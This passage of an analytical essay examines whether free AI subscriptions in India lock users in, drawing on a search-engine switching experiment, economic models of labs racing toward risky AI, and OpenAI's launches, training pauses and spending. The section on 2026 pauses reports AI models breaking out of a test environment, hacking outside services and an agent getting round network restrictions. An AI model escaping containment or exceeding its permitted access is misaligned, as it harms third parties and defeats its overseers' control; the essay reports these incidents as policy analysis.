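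OpenAI's discount for people who try to leave suggests that it isn't sure of keeping its subscribers. Kanchwala reports that subscribers who complete a cancellation survey, complain about the price and name Gemini as their alternative may be offered three months at ₹99 each, a total of ₹297 instead of ₹1,197. But the discount doesn't prove that lock-in is absent, because only people who start to cancel see it. A company with some locked-in customers would also want to limit the discount to people trying to leave and charge everyone else the full price.

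Subscribers also have less reason to renew than they did a year ago. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would show ads in India to both free and Go users, according to IANS's *ChatGPT to run ads in India for users of Free, Go tiers* (2026). A subscriber who renews therefore pays ₹399 a month and still sees ads.

A user who lets Go lapse can stay on ChatGPT's free tier, which has unlimited everyday text, keeps her old conversations and earns OpenAI some advertising income. OpenAI could therefore have a low renewal rate in India and still keep nearly all its users there. That would be bad for subscription revenue but would still support the claim that a free year wins lasting users. The argument about racing also requires that labs expect to earn something from these users, since they would not otherwise hurry to win them.

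Indian spending on apps rose to a record $345 million in the second quarter of 2026, partly because of AI apps, according to Business Standard's *AI, entertainment push app revenue to record $345 mn in Q2* (2026). Expiring offers did not cause the increase, because the quarter ended before the first Airtel subscriptions ran out. The total averages about 47 cents for each of India's 730 million smartphone users, while three months of ChatGPT Go cost about $13.50, nearly thirty times as much. This total may miss payments made outside the app stores, but the gap is large enough to suggest that subscribers will remain a small minority.

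Google has had no test of this kind yet. No one on the Jio offer will finish the 18 months until about the end of April 2027. Even then, the result will be hard to interpret. Users must keep a Jio 5G plan to keep Google AI Pro, so some who appear loyal to Gemini may just be happy with their phone plan.

### What happened when people changed search engine

Search engines have existed long enough for economists to study why people stay with them. Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, paid people to switch from Google to Microsoft's Bing and watched what they did when the payments stopped.

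Researchers recruited American desktop users through an online survey panel in the spring of 2024. Of the 2,354 who installed a browser extension that recorded their searches, 1,461 kept it for two months and met the other conditions for the analysis. About 96% of these were Google users, whom the researchers assigned at random to four groups.

| Group | People | What the researchers did | Bing's share of searches while they paid | Bing's share at the end |
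|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 52 | Showed people how to change their bookmarks | No payment | About 1% |
| Active Choice | 149 | Asked people which search engine they wanted as their default and helped them set it | No payment | 2.5% |
| Switch Bonus | 1,059 | Offered $1, $10 or $25 to use Bing for 14 days, then asked people to choose again | 60% | 22% |
| Default Change | 136 | Offered $10 to use Bing for two days, then gave no further instructions | 73% | About 40% |

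Most of the Switch Bonus group got the $10 offer. The shares in the table exclude those whose Bing pages the researchers altered. The other 65 participants were Bing users, whom the researchers studied separately.

Asking people to choose made almost no difference. Only 1.2% of Google users in the Active Choice group picked Bing, even though switching took almost no effort. Taken alone, this result suggests that Google's users prefer Google and that its default position doesn't matter much.

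In the Switch Bonus group, however, 33% of the people who took $10 and used Bing for two weeks kept it when the researchers asked them to choose again with no money at stake. They had underrated Bing. On a scale from −2 (Google is a lot better) to 2 (Bing is a lot better), their average rating rose by about half a point, which closed a third of the original gap in Google's favour. In a later survey, where people could give more than one reason, 66% of those who had stayed said that Bing was better than they expected, and 57% said that they had got used to it.

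People in the Default Change group agreed to use Bing for only two days, but Bing still had about 40% of their searches a month later because nobody prompted them to reconsider. The Switch Bonus group's figure was 22%. Part of this gap comes from the offers, since 81% accepted the two-day offer and only 58% accepted $10 for two weeks. Among people who switched, Bing's final share was 46% in the Default Change group and 35% in the Switch Bonus group, which suggests that about one switcher in ten stayed with Bing out of inertia.

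The exit survey suggests a higher figure. Of the people in the Default Change group who were still using Bing, 42% said they had forgotten to change back or that it was too much effort, while 38% said they preferred Bing. If those answers are right, nearly one in five switchers (42% of 46%) stayed out of inertia. So experience and inertia each kept a substantial number of people on Bing.

### Inattention matters more than effort

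Allcott and colleagues used these results to estimate a model in which three things keep people with their default: the trouble of switching, wrong beliefs about the alternative, and never thinking about it. In the long run, the share of people who use the alternative is

*s* = (1 − *φ*) × *S*(*q* − *σ* × (1 − *δ*))

Here *φ* is the share of people who never consider switching, *q* is how much better people believe the alternative to be, *σ* is the one-off cost of switching, and *δ* is the discount factor. The function *S* gives the proportion of attentive people whose own tastes lead them to switch. The model multiplies the cost by (1 − *δ*) because a person incurs it once but enjoys the alternative for a long time, so even a moderate cost matters little compared with a lasting improvement.

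The researchers estimated that *σ* is negligible and *φ* is 34%. If half of all people would prefer the alternative once they knew it, only about 33% of all people (0.66 × 0.5) would therefore choose it, even if switching were effortless.

Discussions of chatbot lock-in focus on the switching cost *σ*, which stored memory raises and the import tools from Anthropic and Google lower. If chatbots work like search engines, these tools will lead few people to switch, because most users who stay are inattentive or don't know how good the rivals are. But search engines don't store years of a user's personal conversations, so *σ* could well be larger for chatbots.

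Allcott and colleagues also simulated what would happen without inattention, switching costs or wrong beliefs. Bing's share of the American desktop market would rise from 11% to 24%, so most people would still choose Google. Making Bing the default on every browser would raise its share by 39 points, but would leave users worse off by the equivalent of $73 a year on average, because many who strongly prefer Google would stay on Bing anyway. Asking people to choose a search engine when they first installed Chrome would add only 1.3 points to Bing's share. If browsers started with Bing and asked people to choose after they had tried it, Google's share would fall by 15 points and users would be about as well off as before.

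### How users react when quality falls

The part of the experiment most relevant to the argument about racing tested whether people would use Bing less if its results got worse. For some people in the $10 group, the browser extension reversed the order of Bing's results on every page, so that the least relevant came first. They rated Bing noticeably lower than others did and clicked on its results less, but Bing's share among them fell by only 3.4 percentage points. That estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from zero, and the true fall could have been as large as 9 points.

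The search experiment suggests that existing users react slowly to a drop in quality, even one they notice, so a lab could fall a month behind a rival without losing many of them. Users would also be slow to leave a lab that let its assistant get worse in ways that matter for safety.

The experiment also bears on whether a lab with more users will build a better product from their data. Using Bing's search logs, Allcott and colleagues estimated that access to Google's search and click data would raise the share of Bing searches that lead to a click from 23.5% to 24.8%. They call this part of their work more speculative than the rest. Training a language model on conversations is also quite different from ranking web pages, so this estimate is only a reason to doubt that data from extra users always brings a large advantage.

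### Why chatbots might differ from search

The participants in the experiment were younger, richer and better educated than the average American, and all used desktop computers. Changing a default may be harder on a phone, and Indian users mostly use these assistants on phones. More Google users dropped out of some groups than others, but those who left had rated the two search engines much as those who stayed did.

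The researchers also admitted only people who relied on one search engine. People who already use both can't reveal much about switching, but excluding them means the experiment can't show how common multi-homing is. Other evidence suggests that it is uncommon within a single task. *Market or Markets?* (2024) reports that 82.2% of 131,802 search sessions, defined as runs of searches less than 30 minutes apart, involved only one search engine. Some of those people may have used a different engine on another day.

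Chatbot users know the alternatives better than search users do. Four in five Americans in Zou's survey had tried a second assistant, so probably fewer of them stay with a chatbot because they don't know the alternatives than stay with Google for that reason. That makes chatbots more open to competition than search, at least in the United States. In India, many people first used an assistant through one of the free offers and had nothing to compare it with. They resemble Google users who have never tried Bing, and the experiment suggests that such people often misjudge the alternatives they haven't tried.

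Another difference is that Bing and Google are both free, while a person who does nothing about ChatGPT Go starts paying ₹399 a month. People are more likely to notice a charge on a bank statement than a slightly worse search result. They should therefore be less likely to stay on a paid plan out of inertia, but the charge gives them no reason to leave the free tier.

### Market shares since 2025

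ChatGPT has kept growing while its share of the market has fallen. Business Today's *ChatGPT’s dominance is fading* (2026) reported in June that ChatGPT's share had dropped below 50%, although it had more than 1.1 billion monthly users. Gemini's monthly audience grew by 46% between October 2025 and July 2026. ChatGPT's weekly audience took a year, from August 2025 to August 2026, to grow by about the same percentage.

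Also in 2026, Charles River Associates put ChatGPT's share at about 79%, which is so much higher that the two figures must count different things. One may count visits and the other users, for example. Someone who visits ChatGPT daily and Gemini monthly would add far more to ChatGPT's share of visits than to its share of users. Both figures could be right, so the gap between them is not evidence that ChatGPT lost 30 points in a few months. Claude's share is also small enough to depend heavily on the method.

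A falling share doesn't show that users are leaving. ChatGPT could keep all its users and still lose share if most newcomers chose Gemini. It could also lose share through multi-homing, where people use more than one assistant. If a share below 50% means a share of all monthly users, the assistants together must have had more than 2.2 billion, a total that counts each person once for every assistant they use. A ChatGPT user who adds Gemini would then lower ChatGPT's share without using ChatGPT any less.

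The shares suggest that ChatGPT's early lead did not shut out its rivals. Strong lock-in across the whole market would have made it hard for Gemini to add 300 million monthly users in nine months. But Google could promote Gemini through Android and its search engine, so the market may still be difficult for a newcomer such as Mistral.

### Free tiers, bundles and defaults compared

Among assistants, the free tier has the best record of keeping users. ChatGPT grew mostly without partners, its users in India opened it more than twice as often as Perplexity's users there opened Perplexity, and its audience has kept growing since its rivals caught up in quality. Much of this may be because people prefer ChatGPT.

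Default placement has the strongest causal evidence, since Allcott and colleagues assigned the changes at random, but that evidence comes from browsers. A default search engine gets the queries people type into the address bar without any decision on their part. People still have to open an assistant app that comes with their phone, and Gemini's 14% suggests that many seldom do. The browser evidence is therefore a better guide to assistants that answer from the power button or a search box than to apps that people have to find and open.

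The evidence that users stay after a free offer ends is weakest for telecom bundles. The bundles do attract users, as Perplexity's sudden growth in India shows, and Begeek's report suggests that some of those users kept using Perplexity for at least a few weeks after the first free plans ended.

### What a fair test of lock-in would measure

A test for lock-in has to distinguish users who stay because they like a product from users who stay even though a rival would serve them as well. Counting the users who remain after a free year can't do this, because the count includes both groups. The test also needs a comparison group that never received the offer, because some of the users who stay would have found the product anyway.

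The Indian offers allow such comparisons. Between July and October 2025, Airtel's customers could claim a free premium assistant, while Jio's could not. A researcher with data from both operators could compare how many people in each group used Perplexity a year after the plans expired. Customers choose their operator, though, so the two groups may differ in other ways. Jio's cut-off in November 2026 gives a cleaner comparison. Only people who joined Jio before it could claim Google AI Pro, but those who joined in the weeks before and the weeks after should otherwise be similar. If more of the earlier group still use Gemini in 2029, after the last free plans have ended, the offer had a lasting effect.

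To find out why users stay, a lab or a university could copy Allcott and colleagues' design. It would randomly assign people whose free year had just ended to four groups. The first would get no help, and the second would get a guided choice between assistants. The third would get the same choice and have their history moved to the rival. The fourth would get a small payment to use the rival for two weeks before choosing. If the second group switched much more than the first, inattention had kept people in place. Extra switching in the third group would show how much stored memory had held people back, and extra switching in the fourth would show that people had underrated the rival. If all four groups stayed at similar rates, the simplest explanation would be that they liked the product.

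The researchers would also need to follow paying users for at least a year. In the earlier examples, a free plan can lose money if 95% of subscribers stay each month and make money if 97% do. After one month, the two rates differ by only two people in every hundred, which is easy to mistake for noise. After twelve months, 54% would remain at the lower rate and 69% at the higher. The first Indians to pay for ChatGPT Go after a free year did so in November 2026, so even OpenAI can't have a twelve-month figure for them before November 2027.

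## Whether competition for users speeds up development and release

The search experiment suggests that most existing users would probably stay with a lab that fell a month behind, but labs also compete for new users and for a lead in capability. Competition could make them use more computing power to build stronger models, or release finished models after less testing. Economists' models deal almost entirely with development, and the evidence on release comes mostly from a few episodes at OpenAI.

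### A race for a commercial prize

The economist Li Gan has calculated how much faster competing labs would develop AI than labs bound by a common rule. He modelled three identical labs during a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab's computing power doubles every six months. The lab uses 5% of it for safety research, chooses how much to use for capability research, and uses the rest to serve customers.

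If a lab puts half its computing power into capability research, the period takes 18 months. Halving that share lengthens it to only about 22 months, because a slower lab has more chips by the time it reaches each later stage.

A catastrophe, such as a loss of control over AI, can happen at any time. The danger grows with the models' capability and the speed of each advance, and shrinks as safety researchers learn more. A month's delay gives researchers more time to learn but also keeps dangerous models in use for another month. With Gan's numbers, the extra learning outweighs the extra exposure.

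A catastrophe at any lab wipes out all three. A lab's expected payoff is

exp(−*H*) × exp(−*r* × *T*) × (*p* × *Π* + *B*)

where exp(−*H*) is the probability that no catastrophe happens, *H* being the total danger from all three labs over the period. The lab takes *T* months and discounts the future at a rate *r* of 0.25% a month. *Π* is a commercial prize that the lab wins with probability *p*, and *B* is what the lab is worth whether it wins or not.

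Each month that a lab finishes ahead of a rival multiplies its odds of beating that rival by exp(*κ*), where *κ* measures how decisive an early finish is. With Gan's value of 0.075, a lab that finishes a year ahead of two rivals that finish together has a 55% chance of winning, compared with one in three if all three finished together.

A lab that slows down alone removes only its own third of the danger, but it bears the whole cost of finishing late. It therefore accepts another month's delay only if the same delay by all the labs would lower *H* by at least

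*N* × *r* + *κ* × (*N* − 1) × *π*

where *N* is the number of labs and *π* is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain, which Gan sets at one half. For three labs this comes to 0.0075 + 0.075, or about 0.083. Under a rule that bound all three labs, they would finish together and nobody would lose ground by waiting. They would then accept a month's delay that lowered *H* by only 0.0025.

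The difference in speed is enormous:

| Case | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They race, but an early finish is a fifth less decisive | 25% | 22 months | 66% |
| They race, but an early finish is half as decisive | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| They race, but each lab bears the full danger of its own research | 3% | 37 months | 33% |
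| A lottery decides who wins the prize | 0.3% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule binds all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Racing labs therefore run 69 percentage points more risk than labs under a common rule. Gan estimates how much of this gap comes from the contest for the prize and how much from each lab bearing only part of the danger it adds. Removing the contest first, by turning the prize into a lottery, cuts the risk by 63 points, or 91% of the gap. If each lab first has to bear the full danger of its own research, the risk falls to 33%, and the contest accounts for only the remaining 27 points, or 39%. The contest's share depends on the order because the two causes multiply each other, so Gan averages the two figures and attributes 65% of the gap to the contest. In a version where full-speed development carries a 25% risk instead of 75%, the average is 44%.

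These results describe a hypothetical scenario, not measurements. The 18 months, the 75% and the number of labs come from a worked example by the forecasting group AI Futures Project. Gan also set the share of chips used for research at 50%, then chose *κ* so that the labs in the model would settle on that share. Nothing else in the model could make them go that fast, so the contest accounts for most of their speed in the model. If real labs put half their chips into research because their managers think the danger is small, a model that assumes a 75% danger would wrongly attribute their speed to the prize.

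The 50% share is close to Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI's R&D in 2025. But no value of *κ* produces a 50% share if the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months or the full-speed risk is below about 12%.

### Where lock-in would enter Gan's model

Gan suggests that a moderate *κ* describes a market where being early helps but customers can still switch to a later model. Lock-in would make *κ* larger, because the lab that finished first would keep the customers it won. If lock-in supplied only a fifth of the contest's pull, which is an invented figure, removing it would lengthen the race by about four months and lower the risk from 75% to 66%. This is the best support from a formal model for the argument that buying users makes labs less careful.

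The same model also supports the opposite argument. A user base that no rival can take away belongs in *B*, the part of its value that a lab keeps unless there is a catastrophe. In Gan's baseline, *B* is a third of the prize. If it were as large as the prize, the labs would put about 8% of their computing power into research, and the risk would fall to 49%. Labs therefore face both effects, because lock-in speeds up the race when it applies to users they have yet to win and slows it when it applies to users they already have.

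Labs in the model do not compete for users in the everyday sense. Customers get 45% of each racing lab's computing power, but they pay nothing for it, and a lab loses nothing if they leave. (Gan examines the split between customers and research in a separate paper.) Labs earn money only at the end, for commercial leadership in an AI that can outperform scientists. A lab might value that leadership for reasons unconnected with chatbots, as people who think giveaways matter little would expect. The 65% and 44% are estimates of the effect of a commercial prize, and consumers may account for much or hardly any of it.

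### Market size and shared risk

Rivalry also speeds labs up in other models that start from different assumptions. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) analyses firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety while developing artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. In this model, when more firms share the same total resources, the industry devotes more of them to speed.

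When more than a certain number of firms compete, they keep racing even though reaching the goal has a negative expected value. Dziuda explained in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a firm that stays out would suffer from a catastrophe anyway, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

If lock-in drives smaller labs out of the market, this model implies a slower and safer race, which supports the argument that settled users make labs careful. However, firms that race at an expected loss clearly don't need subscription income to motivate them.

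Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let two firms speed up, slow down or pause whenever they like. A safety threshold, which stands for the state of safety research, rises at a steady speed *g*, while a firm at full speed advances at 1. Disaster can happen only while the more advanced firm is above the threshold, and it ends both firms' profits. Until then, a firm with capability *A*, facing a rival with capability *R*, earns

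exp(*α* × *A* − *β* × *R*)

so *α* measures how much it gains from its own progress and *β* how much it loses from its rival's.

Suppose the rate of disaster above the threshold is a constant *λ*. If *λ* is below (1 − *g*) × (*α* − *β*), the firms race and can't sustain an agreement to keep to the threshold. If *λ* is above (1 − *g*) × *α*, each firm fears disaster enough that racing without limit is no longer an equilibrium, but keeping to the threshold together is. Between these values either outcome is possible, and the firms may race even though both would earn more by holding back.

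With *g* = 0.5, *α* = 2 and *β* = 1, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, so a *λ* of 0.9 could lead to either outcome. If customers reacted half as strongly to better models, *α* and *β* would be 1 and 0.5, the cutoffs would fall to 0.25 and 0.5, and the same *λ* would rule out the unlimited race. Users who are slow to move to a better model, as the search engine users were, would therefore make it easier for firms to hold back.

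Profit in this model depends only on the firms' current capabilities, so a firm that catches up gets its customers back immediately. Even without customer lock-in, the firms race when risk is low. Fudenberg and Koh also find that holding back is harder when each firm can hide its latest model for a while, as labs can with unreleased models. A firm that stops holding back can then build a longer lead before its rival notices.

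### Volunteers in a race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, studied how people behave in a race, whereas firms in a model do whatever pays best. They recruited volunteers online and paired them as rival companies developing a technology. In each round, both players chose between Safe and Unsafe development. A Safe move took a player one step forward, and an Unsafe move took them one and a half steps. An Unsafe move also earned 2 or 2.4 units, depending on the rival's choice, compared with 0.6 or 1 for a Safe move.

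The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player further ahead at the end won 100 units, and if the two players tied, they split the units equally. A winner who had played Unsafe could lose everything earned in the race. The chance of this rose with the share of Unsafe moves, to a maximum of 60% in one group of pairs and 90% in another.

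Fernández Domingos and Han had registered two predictions in advance, and both failed. Players facing the 90% maximum were no more careful than those facing 60%, and a separate test of people's appetite for risk did not predict how they played. The researchers later added a group with a maximum of 10%, whose members chose Unsafe somewhat more often. (One caption in the paper has this the wrong way round, but the test statistics point to more risk-taking at 10%.)

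Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants, and the clearest was that people copied their rivals. When a player had just made a Safe move and was at an average position in the race, the odds of playing Unsafe next were nearly twice as high if the rival had just played Unsafe, enough to turn a 50% chance into about 65%. In the researchers' preplanned analysis, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, the odds were only about a third higher, and the result narrowly missed statistical significance.

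The title's claim about falling behind has weaker support. When both players had just played Safe, each extra step of lead was associated with about 26% lower odds of an Unsafe move, so players who were behind took more risks than those ahead. This result was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. Among players who had just played Unsafe while their rival played Safe, being ahead was associated with slightly more risk-taking.

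If the copying is real, it supports the argument that buying users makes labs less careful, because one lab's early release could lead others to release early too. The effect of being ahead, if real, supports the argument that a lab with a secure lead relaxes. But the players were ahead in development, not in users, and the experiment had no customers. Every pair also competed for the same prize, so the experiment can't show how much of the risk-taking came from competition.

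The Unsafe players also risked only their own winnings, so they may have had more reason to be careful than a lab whose mistakes would mostly hurt other people.

An experiment on lock-in could use the same game with two kinds of prize. In some pairs the winner would take all 100 units, as a lab might if users never switched. In others the players would split the prize according to how close they were at the end. If players in the winner-take-all pairs played Unsafe more often, that would be direct evidence that lock-in makes competitors take more risks.

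### The launch of GPT-4o

OpenAI's launch of GPT-4o in May 2024 shows how a release date can leave little time for safety tests. A Washington Post report, carried by the Sun Journal that July and based on three anonymous insiders, described OpenAI's first big use of its new procedure for testing models for catastrophic risk. Company leaders had set a May launch date, and staff fitted the tests into a single week to meet it. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the tests began.

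A member of the testing team told the newspaper that a week was enough to complete the tests, but conceded that the timing had been "squeezed" and said the company was rethinking its approach. OpenAI's leaders had agreed beforehand that if anything alarming turned up, they would launch an earlier version that the team had already tested. A spokesperson denied that the company had cut corners and said it had held back some multimedia features for more safety work. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, outside testers kept working until late June, more than a month after the launch.

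In 2024, OpenAI therefore had to fit some of its tests for catastrophic risk around the launch of GPT-4o, which was due to power ChatGPT. But the insiders did not name a rival as the reason for the launch date. OpenAI may have wanted to win users, to look ahead of Google or simply to keep to a schedule. This also happened more than two years ago, and OpenAI has since changed how it tests its models.

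### The "code red" of December 2025

Competitors clearly prompted OpenAI's emergency effort at the end of 2025. On 1 December, Sam Altman sent staff a memo calling for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). The company delayed work on advertising and autonomous agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf.

Google released Gemini 3 only weeks before the memo, and it took first place on a popular leaderboard of AI models. Invezz (2025) reported that Gemini's monthly users grew from 450 million in July 2025 to 650 million in October. Most of that growth came well before the memo. The timing suggests that a rival's better model alarmed OpenAI more than a rival's growing audience did, though a better model is alarming partly because users might switch to it.

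With the "code red", Altman wanted to make ChatGPT faster, more reliable, more personal and able to handle a wider range of questions, according to Search Engine Land's *OpenAI hits pause on ChatGPT ads as CEO declares a ‘code red’*. Teams held daily calls, and some employees temporarily changed jobs. OpenAI also put off advertising income, as a company worried about losing users might. Brad Lightcap, its chief operating officer, told a conference that much of the effort was about the models themselves and how quickly they improved, Fortune (2025) reported.

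OpenAI released GPT-5.2 ten days after the memo and less than a month after GPT-5.1. Fidji Simo, who ran the company's consumer and business applications, said that the code red had helped with the release but was not the reason for its date. Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*, also reported that some business customers had been testing the model for several weeks, so OpenAI must have largely finished it before Altman wrote the memo. The code red could have brought the launch forward by a few days or weeks, but it can't have had much effect on the months of development.

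Simo also said that GPT-5.2 was better than earlier models at handling self-harm and users' emotional reliance on the model. This is the company's own description, and it concerns only product safety. Nothing in these accounts suggests that OpenAI shortened its tests for catastrophic risk.

OpenAI's code red is good evidence that competition can redirect a lab's staff and computing power within days. The evidence that competition made development less careful is much weaker. The push to keep users delayed autonomous agents, which may have slowed some of the riskier work for a while. Much of GPT-5.2's advertised improvement was in coding and professional tasks, so OpenAI was also competing for the business customers it had been losing to Anthropic.

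### The training pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, along with four other services. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it was delaying its next model, Astra, because of the model's hacking ability, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training that rewards a model for successful attempts. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) described the pause as the first time the company had paused any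 AI development over safety concerns.

OpenAI paused again in September after an agent in a test environment got round its network restrictions. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) later dated this pause from 20 September to 1 October. According to Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, the company said it would resume only when it was confident it had extra safeguards, and that it expected to "hit pause" again.

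OpenAI's products kept running during both pauses. Forlini reported that work on customer-facing products continued in August. The September pause applied only to internal development and did not affect ChatGPT or the service for outside developers, according to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026).

Any users who left were too few to show up in the totals. ChatGPT's weekly audience kept growing between the end of August and early November, a period that includes the whole September pause. OpenAI's business customers don't seem to have left either, since sales to businesses passed half of its revenue that autumn.

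This counts against the idea that any slowdown sends users to a competitor, but it is a weak test because ChatGPT's users saw no change in the product and most of them probably never heard of the pause. The newly unlimited free messages may also have attracted enough people to hide some departures. The delay to Astra fits the argument about racing more closely, since it kept a better model from customers, but the overall totals can't show how many people would have joined or stayed for it.

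By a rough estimate from Gan's model, if one of three evenly matched labs stops completely for 25 days (about the combined length of the two pauses) while the others carry on, its chance of winning the prize falls from 33% to about 32%. A six-month delay would cut it to 24%. OpenAI lost less than this calculation implies, because it continued smaller-scale training and other research in August. The two short pauses therefore don't show whether a lab would accept a long one.

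OpenAI described its losses as engineering costs and delayed research. It estimated that the new monitoring would use extra computing power equal to about 20% of the computing power being monitored. These losses fall on capability research, and a lab can absorb them without its users noticing. This gives some support both to the view that consumers have little effect on how fast labs develop and to the view that a lab with a large audience can wait.

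The other labs did not pause when OpenAI did. Days before OpenAI's August announcement, Anthropic had said that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). In Gan's model, rivals respond only partly to one lab's restraint. If one lab alone slows to the pace of the common rule, the others cut their research share from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%, compared with 6% if all labs follow the rule. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors are more hopeful, since competitors in their model slow down when one firm can convincingly commit to caution. OpenAI's pauses were a poor test of that model because OpenAI had promised only to resume when it was ready.

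Andrew Freedman, who co-founded the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that the length of such efforts would depend partly on "market pressures". In August 2026 those pressures went beyond competition for users. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, so they had to reassure investors that they were not falling behind, regardless of what their users thought. The US government also opposed a general slowdown. After OpenAI's second pause, Condon reported, President Trump said that the country would not be "putting on brakes" because it was ahead of China.

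## Whether the cost of free users comes out of safety work

OpenAI's training pauses in 2026 delayed its research, but its users noticed little. A lab might also free up resources for its users by leaving safety researchers with fewer chips or less money. Outsiders can't see this directly, but OpenAI's accounts give a fair idea of what free users cost, and Anthropic has estimated how much of its research computing goes to safety.

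### What free users cost OpenAI

OpenAI spent about $34 billion in 2025 and earned $13.07 billion, according to audited accounts reported in Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. The Financial Times verified the documents and OpenAI declined to comment, according to Tolomia's *OpenAI's leaked financials reveal soaring losses as it prepares to go public* (2026).

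| Billions of dollars | 2024 | 2025 | Charged by Microsoft in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 3.70 | 13.07 | |
| Cost of revenue | 2.65 | 7.50 | 6.05 |
| Research and development | 7.81 | 19.18 | 10.59 |
| Sales and marketing | 1.11 | 5.73 | 0.53 |
| General and administrative | 0.91 | 1.57 | 0.04 |
| Operating loss | 8.78 | 20.92 | |

OpenAI's net loss for 2025 was $38.5 billion, much larger than its operating loss, mainly because of an accounting charge from its conversion into a for-profit company. The operating loss is a better measure of how much money the business used. OpenAI's research cost about $4 billion more than Sevilla and colleagues had assumed when they judged that GPT-5 did not earn back its development cost.

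None of these lines separates free users from paying ones. Sevilla and colleagues estimated the cost of free users from reports by The Information that OpenAI had spent over $8 billion on inference in 2025, about $4.5 billion of it on paying users. That leaves around $4 billion for free users, or 40 to 50% of all inference spending.

ChatGPT had perhaps 600 million free weekly users on average that year, so each cost OpenAI about 55 cents a month. In the earlier example of India's free year, OpenAI at least broke even if each free user cost at most 38 cents a month when 95% of subscribers stayed from month to month, or 63 cents when 97% stayed. The 55-cent average falls between the two, but ChatGPT Go users have higher limits than ordinary free users and probably cost more.

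The free tier cost OpenAI $4 billion in 2025, which was only 12% of its spending and equal to about a fifth of its research spending. If OpenAI had closed the free tier and kept every paying customer, it would still have lost about $17 billion.

Sevilla and colleagues also inferred that OpenAI recorded some of the cost of free users as marketing. The Information had reported sales and marketing costs of $2 billion for the first half of 2025, up from $300 million for the whole of 2024. Free access is OpenAI's main way of advertising its products, so the cost of computing for free users could explain the jump.

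The accounts support this only in part. Microsoft supplied about 80% of the cost of revenue, but only $527 million of its charges appear under sales and marketing. If free chats ran on the same mix of suppliers, the marketing line would include at most about $650 million of computing, and most of the $4 billion would be in the cost of revenue. That fits the other figures, since subtracting $4.5 billion for paying users from the $7.5 billion cost of revenue leaves $3 billion. OpenAI could also have used other suppliers for free users and booked more of the cost as marketing. Either way, the cost of free users falls outside the research budget, which presumably covers most safety work.

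OpenAI's spending has since grown sharply. In the third quarter of 2026, its revenue rose by almost 50% from the previous quarter, to $10 billion, and its adjusted operating loss rose from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion, according to *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026). Adjusted figures usually leave out some expenses, such as pay in shares, so this loss is not directly comparable with the one for 2025. Even so, the revenue and loss imply costs of about $21 billion for the quarter, more than 60% of what OpenAI spent in all of 2025.

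Dina gives no figure for free users in 2026. If each still cost 55 cents a month, ChatGPT's 1.1 billion free users would cost about $1.8 billion a quarter, or 9% of the total. Unlimited free messages may have raised the cost since August, and smaller, cheaper models may have lowered it.

### How Anthropic divides its computing power

Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that it treats its computing power as "a single, fungible pool", which it directs among research, model development, customers and internal use. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, quotes this passage and calculates from the company's accounts that paying customers accounted for at most 38% of Anthropic's spending on computing in 2025 and at most 27% in the first half of 2026. The rest went to research, model development, Anthropic's own staff and free users.

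The investor-research site Sacra puts Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs at $18.8 billion for the first nine months of 2026, including $9.9 billion in the third quarter, which leaves about $8.9 billion for the first half. Anthropic therefore spent at most $2.4 billion of that $8.9 billion on paying customers and at least $6.5 billion on everything else.

The free tier's share of that $6.5 billion is unknown. Anthropic records the computing for free users as a sales and marketing expense, and OpenAI may partly do the same. But Anthropic manages its pool of computing "on a total basis rather than by individual workload", so even it may not know precisely what each use costs.

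Anthropic also told investors that demand for its computing power had historically exceeded supply. Gan infers that the company sells less inference than customers would buy because it values using a chip for research above the revenue the chip would earn. If that is right, Anthropic limits sales to protect its research, which is the opposite of what critics of free use fear. But Gan's inference concerns research as a whole, and Anthropic could protect capability research while neglecting safety.

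### What is known about safety spending

In July 2023 OpenAI pledged to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to superintelligence alignment, which means keeping AI far more capable than people under control. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the work, that the alignment team never received anything close to that share and that managers repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned that month and wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI disbanded the team.

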